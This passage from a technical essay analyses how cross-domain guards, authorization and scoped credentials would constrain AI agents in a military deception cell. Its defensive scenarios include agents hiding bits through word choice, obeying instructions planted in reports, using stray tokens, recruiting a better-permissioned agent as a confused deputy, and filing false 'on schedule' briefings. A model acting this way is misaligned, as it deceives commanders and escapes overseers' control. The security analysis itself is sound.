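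Separate enclaves can produce the same effect without a multilevel database. If the staff's Secret network lists the imaginary division and only the cell's network records that it is imaginary, an agent confined to the staff's network will read the false entry but have no access to the correction. The corps would need a way to warn the agent without revealing the plan.

### Tools behind the boundary

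A separate network prevents unauthorized use better than the confidentiality rules do, because those rules let the commander's agent send a request up to the radio tool. If the tool runs only on the deception cell's network and no other network connects to it, the request never arrives. The boundary then limits what the commander's agent can do as well as what it can access. However, the cell will need some way to move data in and out, and the boundary stops protecting the tool as soon as somebody adds a connection for convenience. Like an integrity compartment, it also does not stop the cell's own agent from calling the tool without approval.

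An enclave designed to be isolated may still allow access to other networks. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories reached external systems from test environments that were meant to be isolated.

The false report can reach the commander without any connection to the deception cell's network, because both engineer reports, the agent and the briefing are on the staff's Secret network. Even if the deception cell's network were in another building, the commander could still read that the crossing is on schedule, whether or not that network ran the same model weights.

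## Cross-domain guards

A deception cell needs to exchange information with other networks. Its planners need the real positions of the corps's units to make the false ones believable, and they may need to warn the staff not to count a division that does not exist. Somebody could carry files across on a disk, but the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) treats a disk as a temporary connection that often lacks the checks of a permanent one. The usual alternative is a cross-domain solution, a system that controls how people and programs view or move information between security domains.

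A security domain is a network or group of systems under one authority and one security policy. Compartments and special access programs help define a domain, according to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a set of Pentagon slides (Adam, 2023). The cell's Secret network and the staff's are therefore separate domains. Engineers call the more restricted one the high side and the other the low side.

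A cross-domain guard is a device that inspects and filters data passing between security domains. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) against relying on a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk.

### Kinds of cross-domain solution

The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) defines three kinds:

- An access solution lets a person view several networks from one device without moving data between them. Keyboard and mouse signals go down to the low side and a picture of its screen comes back up. According to Adam, this is the most widely deployed kind.
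- A transfer solution moves files or messages between networks, in one direction or both. It usually filters them on the way.
- A multilevel solution keeps data with different labels in one system, as the cover-story databases did. In guidance last updated in 2021, the Australian Signals Directorate called these systems very difficult to assure and noted that Australia had authorized none.

Access solutions depend on the person at the screen to keep the networks apart. The Australian Signals Directorate lists typing or pasting into the wrong window as a known risk. An agent that works by reading screens would pose a greater risk, because everything it reads on either network enters the same context. It could put the decoy plan into a staff briefing without moving a file. Users also need clearance for the most restricted network on display, which would rule out the agent that advises the commander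 but not the deception cell's own agent.

Many transfer solutions include a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. It is often an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends building a two-way solution from two separate one-way paths, each with its own filters.

In the corps, a diode from the staff's network to the cell's would let the cell's planners receive unit positions without leaking anything back by that route. It could still carry a request for false radio traffic to the cell. A diode in the opposite direction would block the request but could carry a leak.

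### The NSA's approved list

In the United States, a National Security Agency (NSA) office sets requirements for these systems and oversees their testing. It replaced an earlier joint office in 2019, and a 2022 presidential memorandum confirmed its national role. The office keeps a baseline list of solutions available for deployment. Adam says that a solution must be on the list before anyone deploys it, although networks for special access programs, which could include a deception network, may follow a different approval process. The department also keeps a "sunset list" of older solutions that their owners have to replace.

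"Raise the Bar" is the office's program for making cross-domain solutions more secure. The NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes it as a strategy covering their design, development, assessment, implementation and use. It applies to every solution that protects US classified information and to those sold for export. The office updates the requirements each year and keeps them on Intelink, a restricted government network. Adam names a version from July 2022, and later versions may differ.

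The program's published aims concern security and meeting mission needs. A guard's place on the baseline list is therefore evidence that it resists attack and enforces its owner's rules. The owner decides whether those rules cover accuracy.

### One message through a transfer guard

Suppose an allied division is fighting under the corps, and the commander is spending the day at the division's command post. The screens there connect to a coalition network, a separate security domain from the US Secret network. Both are Secret, and the corps treats its own as the high side. As in the false report case, the command-facing agent has read that the bridging equipment is late, but it writes a one-paragraph summary saying the crossing is on schedule. It marks the summary Secret and releasable to the allies.

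Australia publishes its inspection rules, mainly in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026). A guard that follows them might handle the summary like this, though real products can arrange the steps differently.

1. Format check. The guard confirms that the summary is a permitted type of file. It looks at the file's header as well as its name, and checks that the contents follow the specification for that type. This tests whether the file is what it claims to be. The summary is an ordinary document and passes.
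2. Breaking down and rebuilding. The guard takes the file apart, discards macros, unneeded metadata and anything else that does not belong, and builds a clean copy. It may also convert the document to another format, such as plain text. This step tests whether each part conforms to the specification and removes what doesn't. The sentence about the crossing comes through unchanged.
3. Label check. The guard compares the summary's marking with the markings that the coalition network may receive. This tests whether the label permits the transfer. It cannot establish that the author chose the right label, but here the author did.
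4. Word and pattern filters. The guard searches the text for listed words, such as "decoy" or the name of an operation, and for patterns, such as map references. This tests whether the text contains anything on the list. The summary contains nothing on it.
5. Malware scan. Several antivirus programs examine the file. If it contained a program, the guard would run that program in an isolated environment and watch what it did. This tests for malicious code, and the summary has no code.
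6. Human release. An officer reads the summary, approves it and signs it digitally. The review tests whether the contents meet the release policy, and the signature lets the guard detect any later change. The allies are allowed to know the crossing schedule, so the officer approves.
7. Log entry. The guard records the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) recommends recording who authorized it, what moved, where, when, why and how. The entry tests nothing, but it lets an investigator trace the message later.

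The commander then reads that the crossing is on schedule. Every check did its job.

When a guard rebuilds a file, it preserves any false sentence the file contains. The Australian Signals Directorate wants the new file to keep the old one's meaning while its underlying data changes, because a guard that altered the meaning would be useless.

The Department of Defense requires a human reviewer who knows the subject, so an engineer officer might remember that the equipment is late. But the stated goal of the review is to confirm that the information meets the security policy. An officer who released the summary without checking the schedule would have done what the policy requires. This would be true even if people could reliably review messages in bulk.

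Filters built to stop sensitive detail can delay an accurate report and let a false one through. An honest agent might write that two bridging companies are a day late and give their location. The map reference would match a pattern in step 4, and the guard would hold the message until somebody reviewed it. A false report that they are "on schedule" is vague enough to pass at once.

### Why free text is hard to filter

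Many military messages have a fixed format. A supply report, for example, might consist of a unit number, an item, a quantity and a time. The guard can hold a complete description of what each field may contain and reject everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends giving such messages a dedicated classification field, which the guard can check without interpreting the rest.

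A format check establishes little about what free text means, because almost any sequence of sentences is a valid paragraph. A word filter that stops "the northern bridges are decoys" will miss "nobody expects to drive across the northern bridges". People can paraphrase too, but a language model does it routinely and may avoid a listed word by chance while summarizing. A longer list would catch more paraphrases but also block more harmless messages.

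A paragraph can also hide information that its reader never notices. A model could encode one bit by choosing between "begin" and "start", and both versions would read normally. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the methods of hiding data inside valid data "effectively unlimited" and concludes that a guard handling complex data can only reduce how much leaks this way.

Guards remove macros because a computer might carry out the instructions in them, but a language model may also act on instructions in ordinary English. If a staff report ends with a request to put the northern radio network on the air, a guard can convert the report to plain text, find no malware and deliver the request intact to the cell's agent. To remove the request, the guard would have to tell an instruction from a description.

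Another language model could attempt that or look for paraphrased secrets, and it would probably catch things that a word list misses. But Christodorescu and colleagues' objection to using language models as monitors applies here too.

### How much a field can carry

Information theory gives an upper limit for a fixed field. If the sender can choose among N values, each message carries at most log₂ N bits. Suppose the cell reports the availability of a unit to the staff with one of eight status codes, and the guard sends exactly one code every ten minutes:

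log₂ 8 = 3 bits per message

144 messages a day × 3 bits = 432 bits a day

This limit holds however clever the sender is, as long as the guard controls the timing. If the sender may stay silent instead, silence becomes a ninth choice and the limit rises slightly. If the sender can also choose exactly when to send, the timing can carry more information.

The free-text figures below assume one paragraph every ten minutes.

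| What the sender can choose | Bits per message | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight codes | 3 | 432 |
| One of eight codes, or silence | 3.17 | about 456 |
| Two equally natural wordings at each of 40 places in a paragraph | 40 | 5,760 |
| Any 1,000 characters from a set of 64 | 6,000 | 864,000 |

The last row overstates how much information readable English can carry, because most strings of characters are gibberish. The third row is closer to the amount a model could hide in a paragraph that looks normal. If the length of the text is not limited, a model could hide any amount of information in it.

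Even 432 bits a day could reveal the positions of thirteen decoys to an accomplice on the staff's network who knew how they were encoded, because a ten-digit map reference takes only about 33 bits. Sending one code an hour would cut the limit to 72 bits a day, or two positions, but the staff would wait longer for each update.

Limiting capacity does much less to stop false reports, because a false report needs no more data than a true one. A field with only two values, "on schedule" and "late", carries at most one bit, which is enough to mislead the commander about the crossing.

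### Leaks, requests and planted material

A guard between the cell's network and the staff's would stop the deception appendix at the label check if the appendix's label included the deception category. If a planner had retyped the appendix as a plain Secret document, only the word filter and the human reviewer would be left to catch it. The word list is sensitive because it might contain the name of the deception, so it should stay on the cell's side. This fits the Department of Defense's rule that the more restrictive domain manages the solution. If the cell sends out only status codes, the appendix cannot cross even with the wrong label, and any leak would have to fit within the capacity limit.

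The guard is also effective against unauthorized use. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a cross-domain solution block everything except what a rule permits. If the corps permits only position reports and supply returns to enter the cell's network, the guard rejects a call to the radio tool because it matches no permitted format. This action limit disappears if someone adds tool requests to the permitted formats. The guard would then check the sender and the form of the request, but it could not verify the commander's approval unless the request had to carry proof of it. Permitting free text brings back the risk that the cell's agent will act on a sentence in a report.

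A cross-domain guard may be in the wrong place to catch the inherited falsehood, because the signals staff log the imaginary division on their own network and the false entry never passes through the guard.

Planted material can also arrive from outside. Nextgov's *Bridging the gap*, written by two engineers from the cross-domain company Everfox, proposes automatically feeding social media posts and commercial images through transfer solutions to AI tools on classified networks. A post that the deception cell had planted for the enemy could enter this way as a clean, properly formatted file.

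A guard could at least record where the post came from. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking the origin of data and telling high-side users when it has come from outside their network. For an agent, that notice would have to stay attached to the text in the model's input, where it might lead the model to treat the post with caution. But origin alone doesn't show whether a post is genuine, because a real photograph of an enemy column and a planted photograph of a dummy one can come from the same website.

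### Admitting only sourced fields

The guard in the earlier example let the false summary through because it had nothing to compare the summary with. The corps could change that by refusing free text and requiring a source for each value:

1. The engineers' own system digitally signs every report. One field gives the time at which the bridging equipment will arrive.
2. The agent asks the guard to send the arrival time and cites a report by number. It does not supply the time itself.
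3. The guard verifies the signature, confirms that no newer report on the equipment exists, and copies the time from the report.
4. The guard compares the arrival time with the planned time of the crossing and sets the status field to "late".

The guard uses the engineers' value, so the agent cannot report the crossing as on schedule through this channel. This would limit what the agent can tell the commander even if the model were trying to deceive him, but it would not change the model's disposition. The Australian Signals Directorate already expects guards to verify signatures and check formats, but its guidance does not go as far as comparing a report with its source.

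Step 3 checks for a newer report because an old report can be genuine but misleading. Without the check, the agent could cite last week's report, which showed the equipment arriving on time. The agent could also omit the bridging equipment and report only good news. The guard could prevent such omissions by sending the latest value for every item on a fixed list, whether or not the agent asked for it, but the agent would then add almost nothing to what the commander could read in a database table.

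The signed sources can also be wrong. If the cell has put its imaginary division into the staff's records as a cover story, the guard will verify the signature and pass the entry on. Sourced fields prevent the agent from adding falsehoods, but they don't filter out those already in the source.

The larger drawback is that the fields leave information out. A commander may want to know whether the enemy will move his reserve, and no signed record holds the answer. The agent might notice that the northern division has drawn no fuel or rations, but this useful warning is lost if nobody has planned a field for it and the guard accepts only planned fields. Each new field also needs a rule, which somebody has to test. Adam says that agencies can often give an existing product new rules or formats, which is usually the quickest and cheapest approach. A completely new one takes at least two to five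 years and costs millions of dollars.

A mixed report would keep some of the benefit. The guard could fill in the checked fields and pass the agent's paragraph beside them, marked as unverified. If the paragraph described the crossing as on schedule and the field read "late", the commander could see the conflict. This would work for bridges, fuel and unit positions, where there are sources to check against and the facts fit into fields. It would help less with the judgments he most wants advice on, and he would have to read the fields as carefully as the prose.

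The checks would also have to cover every route from the agent to the commander. At his own headquarters, he reads the agent's briefing on the same network where the agent wrote it, so the briefing never passes through a cross-domain guard. The corps would need to put the same source checks between the agent and his screen, and close any chat window or voice link that bypassed them.

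## Security authorization and mission approval

Before the corps can run its command-facing agent, or put source checks between the agent and the commander's screen, an official has to grant the software an authority to operate, which lets a computer system run on a military network. The northern deception needs mission approval, which lets a commander carry out a particular deception. Different people grant the two approvals, on different grounds.

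Security authorization and mission approval are separate, and neither implies the other. A corps may hold an authority to operate for a radio deception tool all year without anyone having approved a false transmission. A general who approves a deception has not thereby accepted the risk of an officer drafting the false orders with a chatbot on a personal laptop.

### Authority to operate

The Defense Department has long used the Risk Management Framework, a process from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes computer security standards for the US government. The command-facing agent would go through it roughly as follows:

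1. Engineers draw the authorization boundary, which encloses the components that an official will assess together. It might include the model, the surrounding software, the search index and every tool on the agent's list.
2. They rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause.
3. They choose security controls from NIST's catalogue, put them in place and describe them in a security plan.
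4. Assessors test the controls and list the weaknesses that remain.
5. The authorizing official, a senior person who answers for the risk, reads the findings and grants or refuses the authority to operate. A grant can carry conditions and an end date.
6. Staff monitor the system for changes and new weaknesses, and the official can withdraw the authority.

The official accepts whatever risk is left after step 4, so an authorized system may have known faults.

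The commander's briefing agent and the radio tool are safer in separate authorization boundaries. A boundary blocks nothing by itself, but it affects who examines a connection. If the agent and the tool share a boundary, the link between them is internal, and NIST lets organizations approve internal connections by class instead of one at a time. If they are in separate boundaries, any exchange between them needs its own agreement, so somebody has to explain why the agent should be able to reach a transmitter.

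Secrecy complicates this review because the official who authorizes the agent may not be on the deception access roster, and he cannot assess a connection to a tool he does not know exists. The deception cell's own authorizing official does know about the tool, so the cell's system should refuse requests from any account that its owners have not named, regardless of what the agent's authorizing official has approved.

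In September 2025, the Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace periodic, paper-heavy reviews with automated checks and continuous monitoring through five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Automated monitoring works well when software can check a fact against a record, such as whether someone has added the radio tool to the agent's list since the last assessment. It would not detect a briefing that describes late equipment as on schedule unless engineers had built a check for that.

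### Three controls from the NIST catalogue

NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains hundreds of controls. Three of them bear directly on keeping the agent away from the deception tools:

- Information-flow enforcement requires a system to let data move only where the owner's policy permits. A cross-domain guard is one way to meet it.
- Separation of duties requires an organization to divide sensitive work so that no one person can misuse it alone. The officer who writes the false radio traffic would not also manage the list of accounts that can transmit it.
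- Least privilege requires that users, and programs acting for them, get only the access that their tasks need. An agent that searches records and drafts briefings does not need a radio tool.

The catalogue lets each organization write its own flow policy. A corps could write one that lets the commander's agent call the radio tool and still satisfy the first control, as long as its software enforced that policy. The assessor would probably object under least privilege, but only if he knew what the tool did.

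Software can implement the first control as a limit on access and the third as a limit on actions. The second control originally applied to people, and two agents running on the same model may be a poor substitute for two officers.

### NIST's unfinished overlays for agents

The catalogue predates AI agents, so NIST is adapting it through control overlays, each a ready-made selection of controls and guidance for one kind of system. NIST (2025) proposed overlays for AI in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

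On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of September 29 had directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Earlier documents keep their old wording, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

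NIST has not published an overlay for AI agents. At the start of December 2026, the only draft it listed was an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. NIST has published other advice on agents, including ten principles for agent identity, described in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, but it published these in a blog post. An assessor testing the corps's agent still has to adapt the general catalogue.

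The finished overlays may not cover the false report either. NIST describes their focus as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An agent can write a false report without disclosing a secret, altering the engineer reports or interrupting the service.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* covers a NIST workshop report that separates attacks on AI systems from the harm that a technically secure system can cause through wrong outputs or unintended actions. NIST is considering a separate part of its incident guidance for this kind of harm.

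The other effort is a set of voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on October 16, 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The system is the source of the harm in a control incident, rather than the target, as it is in an ordinary security incident.

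If the commander's agent transmitted false traffic on its own initiative, that would probably be a control incident. If it did so because an enemy had planted an instruction in a staff report, the definition would exclude it, since the agencies treat actions prompted by an adversary as instructed. The false report is harder to classify because nobody instructed the agent to mislead anyone, but a wrong statement compromises a control only if the commander relies on the agent's own reports to oversee it. The practices are mainly for organizations that train and test agents, although a headquarters could adopt them.

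### Who approves a deception

The military deception officer completes a deception plan and presents it to the commander, who gives only tentative approval. In the US Army, final approval comes from two echelons above the command that originated the plan, to keep deceptions at different levels consistent.

If a division under the corps wants to build a dummy bridging site in its sector, the division commander can propose the site and the corps commander can support it, but the headquarters above the corps must approve it. The same rule applies to deceptions that support operations security, provided they serve an approved security plan. Military deception in the narrow sense follows joint and Defense Department instructions. The corps's northern deception falls into this category because it is part of a joint plan. Combatant commands can add their own requirements, and some methods of deception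 need separate approval.

Mission approval is much more specific than an authority to operate. The plan states what the enemy should do and what he must believe to do it. A schedule gives every deception event a unique number and states when and where it will happen and who will control it. Staff, and possibly software, can compare a proposed transmission with this schedule, whereas the radio tool's authority to operate contains no such list.

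The two permissions also end separately. The plan names the first commander with authority to end the deception, who might do so because it has succeeded, the enemy has discovered it or the mission has changed. The radio tool would still be authorized to operate the next day. If the cell's agent had a standing task to keep the northern network busy, it could go on transmitting until someone canceled the task.

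Legal staff check the plan against US law, treaties, the rules of engagement, and presidential and departmental policy. They look for perfidy, violations of the ban on misleading one's own side, misuse of the Red Cross emblem or a flag of truce, and troops who would fight in enemy uniform. Any deception that deliberately targets someone outside the enemy's military decision-making needs further legal review.

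Lawyers can read a fixed radio script before anyone transmits it. If a model writes the traffic during the operation, they can review only the plan and the model's instructions beforehand. The model might then add an ambulance convoy under the Red Cross that no lawyer has considered, to make the imaginary division more convincing. To prevent this, someone has to read each message before it goes out, or the tool has to be restricted to messages that the lawyers have seen.

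### When a tool, prompt or model changes

Under NIST's framework, a significant change to a system can reopen its authorization. NIST's examples include a new or upgraded application and a change in how the system processes information. Deciding whether a change is significant still requires judgment, and there is no equivalent published guidance on which software changes reopen mission approval.

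| Change | Authority to operate | Mission approval |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool on an agent's list | Probably needs review, because it adds a function and perhaps a connection | Needs review if the tool delivers the deception in a way that the plan did not include |
| A new standing prompt | Staff can easily treat it as a routine edit | Needs review if it alters the story, the target or the events |
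| A new model version | Arguably significant, but the official may accept updates in advance | No clear trigger, because the written plan stays the same |

A change to the agent's prompt is the most likely to escape notice. An administrator might add the sentence "help to hold the enemy's reserve in the north by all available means" to the agent's standing instructions. The programs, accounts and network connections would stay the same, so a system scan would find little to report, even though the agent would now have a reason to look for a transmitter.

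A Defense Department instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 adds duties for new models. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the department's components must confirm before deployment that an AI capability performs well enough on benchmarks, then keep monitoring those benchmarks while it is in use. They must also record the models and versions they use to generate or test software, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions.

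None of these duties automatically reopens the authorization when the model version changes. The version records concern models that produce or test software, so they may not cover the model that writes the commander's briefing. A new model might answer more questions about bridges correctly but also be more likely to leave out bad news, and it would pass a benchmark that doesn't test for omissions.

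A sensible rule would be to seek approval again when a change to the deception cell's model could alter what the enemy receives, and to run the new version against the approved schedule before ruling that out. The Army does not send a plan back up the chain whenever a radio operator changes, but an operator works from a script, while the model may also write it.

### What the supplier allows

A commercial model comes with a third layer of permission, the supplier's usage terms. In February 2026, Reuters reported a dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies over how far these terms should restrict the military.

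Pentagon officials argued that they should be able to deploy commercial AI tools as long as they complied with American law. They wanted the tools on classified networks without many of the companies' standard restrictions. Anthropic had told them that it did not want its technology used to target weapons autonomously or to conduct surveillance inside the United States. It also said it was committed to supporting national security work and that the talks were productive. Its models were then the only ones available in classified settings, where third parties provided them and the government was still bound by Anthropic's policies.

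OpenAI had just agreed to drop many of its usual restrictions for GenAI.mil, although some remained. It said the agreement covered only unclassified use and that anything further would need a new or modified agreement. Google and xAI had made similar deals.

Anthropic's two stated objections don't concern misleading an enemy general, and many ruses are lawful, so this dispute would probably not decide whether the corps's cell could use a given model. A contract that required only compliance with American law might allow more than the military's own rules do. The US Army describes some deception of the media as contrary to Defense Department policy, which such a contract may not incorporate, though soldiers would have to obey the policy regardless of the contract.

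A company with no connection to a classified enclave has little means of checking whether its customer follows the usage terms. The safeguards that companies train into their models affect how the models tend to behave, and changing the contract does not remove them. The deception cell might therefore have a contract that permits false orders and a model that refuses to write them, or the reverse.

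### Two precedents with people

The Office of Strategic Influence shows how an organization can start work before anyone has settled what it may do. The Pentagon created it in November 2001 to build support abroad for the war on terrorism. On February 19, 2002, the *New York Times* reported that the office was developing plans to supply foreign media with news items, some possibly false. Critics feared that such stories would also reach American readers (Gilmore, 2002, *Strategic Influence Office 'Closed Down,' Says Rumsfeld*). On February 20, the Department of Defense (2002) said the office's charter was still under development.

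Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced the closure of the Office of Strategic Influence on February 26. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Department News Briefing* (2002), he denied that the department had planted false stories or ever would, but admitted that he could not be sure what the office's staff had discussed. Its director, Brigadier General Simon Worden, later insisted to Jordan (2004) that none of its plans involved misinformation. Jordan's *The Demise of the Office of Strategic Influence*, a student paper for the National War College, relies heavily on interviews with Worden and one of his staff.

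The office had funding and a team working in Pakistan before the Pentagon had agreed its charter. Department lawyers objected that the work fell outside the military's usual responsibilities. Jordan reports that Worden overcame the objection by briefing the lawyers' leaders in person and convincing them that the work was militarily relevant and had Rumsfeld's support. The public affairs office remained opposed. Worden's office closed after a week of bad publicity, with its charter still unsigned.

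Closing the Office of Strategic Influence did not end its work. Rumsfeld said at the time that other offices would carry on the appropriate activities, and *The Office of Strategic Influence Is Gone* (2002), by the media watchdog FAIR, pointed to his later suggestion that the office's programs had continued. A headquarters could make both mistakes with an agent, by connecting it to a tool for a trial while approval is pending and by removing it after an incident but leaving the tool open to other accounts.

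The second precedent concerns the ban on misleading one's own side. *Another Runaway General* (Hastings, 2011), published in *Rolling Stone*, alleged that the command of Lieutenant General William Caldwell, who ran the training of Afghan forces, had ordered an information operations (IO) team to manipulate visiting US senators into providing more troops and money. The team's leader, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Holmes, said the command wanted profiles of the visitors and ways to pressure them. In March 2010, he took a written order to a military lawyer, who replied, "The short answer is that IO doesn't do that." The command rewrote the order to allow only profiles from public records and denied using the team to influence visitors.

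An Army investigation found the allegation against Caldwell unsubstantiated, and the Defense Department's inspector general agreed in July 2011. According to the Associated Press' *Pentagon clears three star general of allegations* (2011), the Army concluded that Caldwell's organization had no psychological operations unit and that preparing information packages about visitors was neither illegal nor improper. The Army had not published its report, and Holmes and a colleague later sued for the records, as Courthouse News' *Officer Says Army Slimed Him for Refusing to Conduct Illegal Psy-Ops* reported. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, both Holmes and Caldwell's staff said the command never performed information operations on the senators.

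The case therefore helps show how the rule works in practice, but it is poor evidence that a deception unit turned on its own government. Public affairs staff routinely prepare profiles of visitors, but Holmes objected to who was being asked to do it and why. He knew what his team was for, suspected that the order was improper and asked a lawyer. A general-purpose agent belongs to no such branch, so the same order would look like ordinary research, and whether the agent raised a concern would depend on its disposition.

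### The four test cases

An authorization review could help prevent deception documents from leaking to the agent. Assessors can put a dummy document marked with the deception category in a shared folder and check whether the agent's search returns it. But they cannot test whether a planner will save the real deception appendix without that marking.

An agent that obeys its commander perfectly could still use the deception tool without authority, because the commander cannot give final approval to a deception that his own corps originates. If he asks the agent for help in holding the enemy's reserve in the north, it might treat the request as permission, since he is the most senior person it deals with. Even a direct order from him to transmit would not be enough unless the transmission belonged to an approved plan.

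An agent that advises the commander can mistake its own side's deception for fact even when every permission is in order, because the corps's signals staff may log the traffic from an approved deception as real. The approving headquarters could refuse any plan that does not explain how the staff will keep this traffic out of the commander's picture of the situation. Doctrine already makes the deception officer responsible for keeping it out, but the officer needs to know that an agent reads the log.

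The false report also breaches none of the three permissions. The agent has its authority to operate, it needs no mission approval to write a briefing, and the supplier's terms restrict the customer, who is the person misled here. An authorizing official could still make accurate reporting a condition of the authority to operate. The nearest control in NIST's catalogue, information output filtering, requires an organization to check that a program's output matches the expected content. It is usually meant to catch signs of an attack, such as a database query that returns far more records than it should. The official could apply it to the agent by requiring source checks on every briefing.

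## Scoped credentials and separate agent identities

An authority to operate covers a whole system, often for months or years, but other software must still allow or refuse each tool call made by an agent in that system. That decision depends on which agent is calling and what that agent may do. A scoped credential supplies both facts in a signed token that lets its holder perform only named operations on named systems for a limited time.

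### An account for the agent

Letting the commander's agent log in as the commander is the quickest way to connect it, but it would then have all his rights, including access to the deception appendix, and the records would attribute its actions to him. People commonly lend agents their own credentials this way, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The corps could then record that the agent acts for the commander but grant it far fewer rights than he has.

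Government guidance on agent identities and credentials is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organizations, so that access systems could tell agents from people and link each agent to a user. The center also asked the public how to limit an agent to the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how an agent might convey the intent of an action. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

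### Two tokens and a refused call

The NIST project may use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current rules on permissions, which date from July 28. They build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The client is the software that makes requests for the agent, the server offers the tools, and a separate authorization server issues access tokens.

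Suppose the corps puts its ordinary tools and its decoy tool on one server, and the authorization server issues these tokens:

| Field | Command-facing agent | Deception agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for | Corps commander | Deception officer |
| Target system | Corps operations server | Corps operations server |
| Permitted operations (scopes) | units:read, orders:draft | decoys:schedule |
| Expires | After 10 minutes | After 10 minutes |

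The commander asks his agent for help in holding the enemy's reserve in the north.

1. The model produces a tool call to switch on the decoy emitters at the northern site at 0200.
2. The client sends the call to the server with the agent's token attached.
3. The server checks the signature, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the token. It matches.
4. The server checks that the token has not expired and that the authorization server issued it for this server. Both checks pass.
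5. The server looks for decoys:schedule among the token's scopes and does not find it. It returns error 403, "insufficient_scope", and the emitters stay off.

The refusal can itself leak information. The Model Context Protocol recommends that the server name the missing scope in its reply and that a client acting for a user then request a new token that includes it. This helps with ordinary software, but here it would reveal to an uncleared agent that the corps schedules decoys and prompt the client to request permission to schedule them. The authorization server has to refuse that request without referring it to the commander, who might approve it to get on with his work. The corps could also leave the scope out of the reply or give it a neutral name.

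Running the decoy tool on its own server would be safer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens issued for other servers, so that server would reject the agent's token at step 4. However, authorization is optional under the protocol, and the rules are not meant for tools that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the client. Such programs take their credentials from the computer they run on. If an engineer installed the decoy tool as a local program on the machine that runs the commander's agent, the tool might never check a token.

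An ordinary token also works for anyone who obtains it. NIST warns that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent pursuing a goal may find stray credentials and use them. If the commander's agent found the deception agent's token in a log and used it, the server would accept the token. A short expiry time limits the damage. The corps could also use tokens that work only with a secret key held by the deception agent.

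### The confused deputy

The commander's agent could also ask the deception agent to switch on the emitters. The deception agent would send the call with its own token, and every check would pass.

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Engineers had given the company's compiler, a program that translates customers' code, permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

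Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's, which it could not keep apart. Checking for the billing file by name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. His colleagues let the compiler choose which authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

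*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition for agents. If R is the set of permissions, the deputy is confused when it acts on a request for which

(requester, resource) ∉ R but (deputy, resource) ∈ R.

The commander's agent does not have the right to use the decoy emitters, but the deception agent does. This creates a confused deputy risk, in which the commander's agent gets the deception agent to operate the emitters on its behalf. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers language models particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant, an agent without the right launches a new agent that has it.

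The remedy is for a deputy to use only the rights that everyone in the chain of requests holds:

usable rights = rights(commander) ∩ rights(his agent) ∩ rights(deception agent)

The two agents' tokens have no scope in common, so the server refuses the call. The server has to check the advisory agent's scopes because the commander may have the right to use the decoys himself. If it checked only the permissions of the commander and the deception agent, the advisory agent could use the decoys through the deception agent.

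OAuth has a token-exchange extension that can record who is acting for whom, but according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), OAuth's designers did not plan for long chains of agents. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter research prototype. Each grant lists a purpose, types of data, operations, recipients and the number of further handovers allowed. An agent can't pass on more rights than it has, and revoking a grant cancels every grant made from it.

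The researchers planted malicious instructions in 45 simulated office tasks. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 tasks and another in 44. The prototype blocked all of these actions, although the models remained as easy to mislead as before. In a separate study of 90 longer runs, the prototype cut leakage from 0.844 to 0.20.

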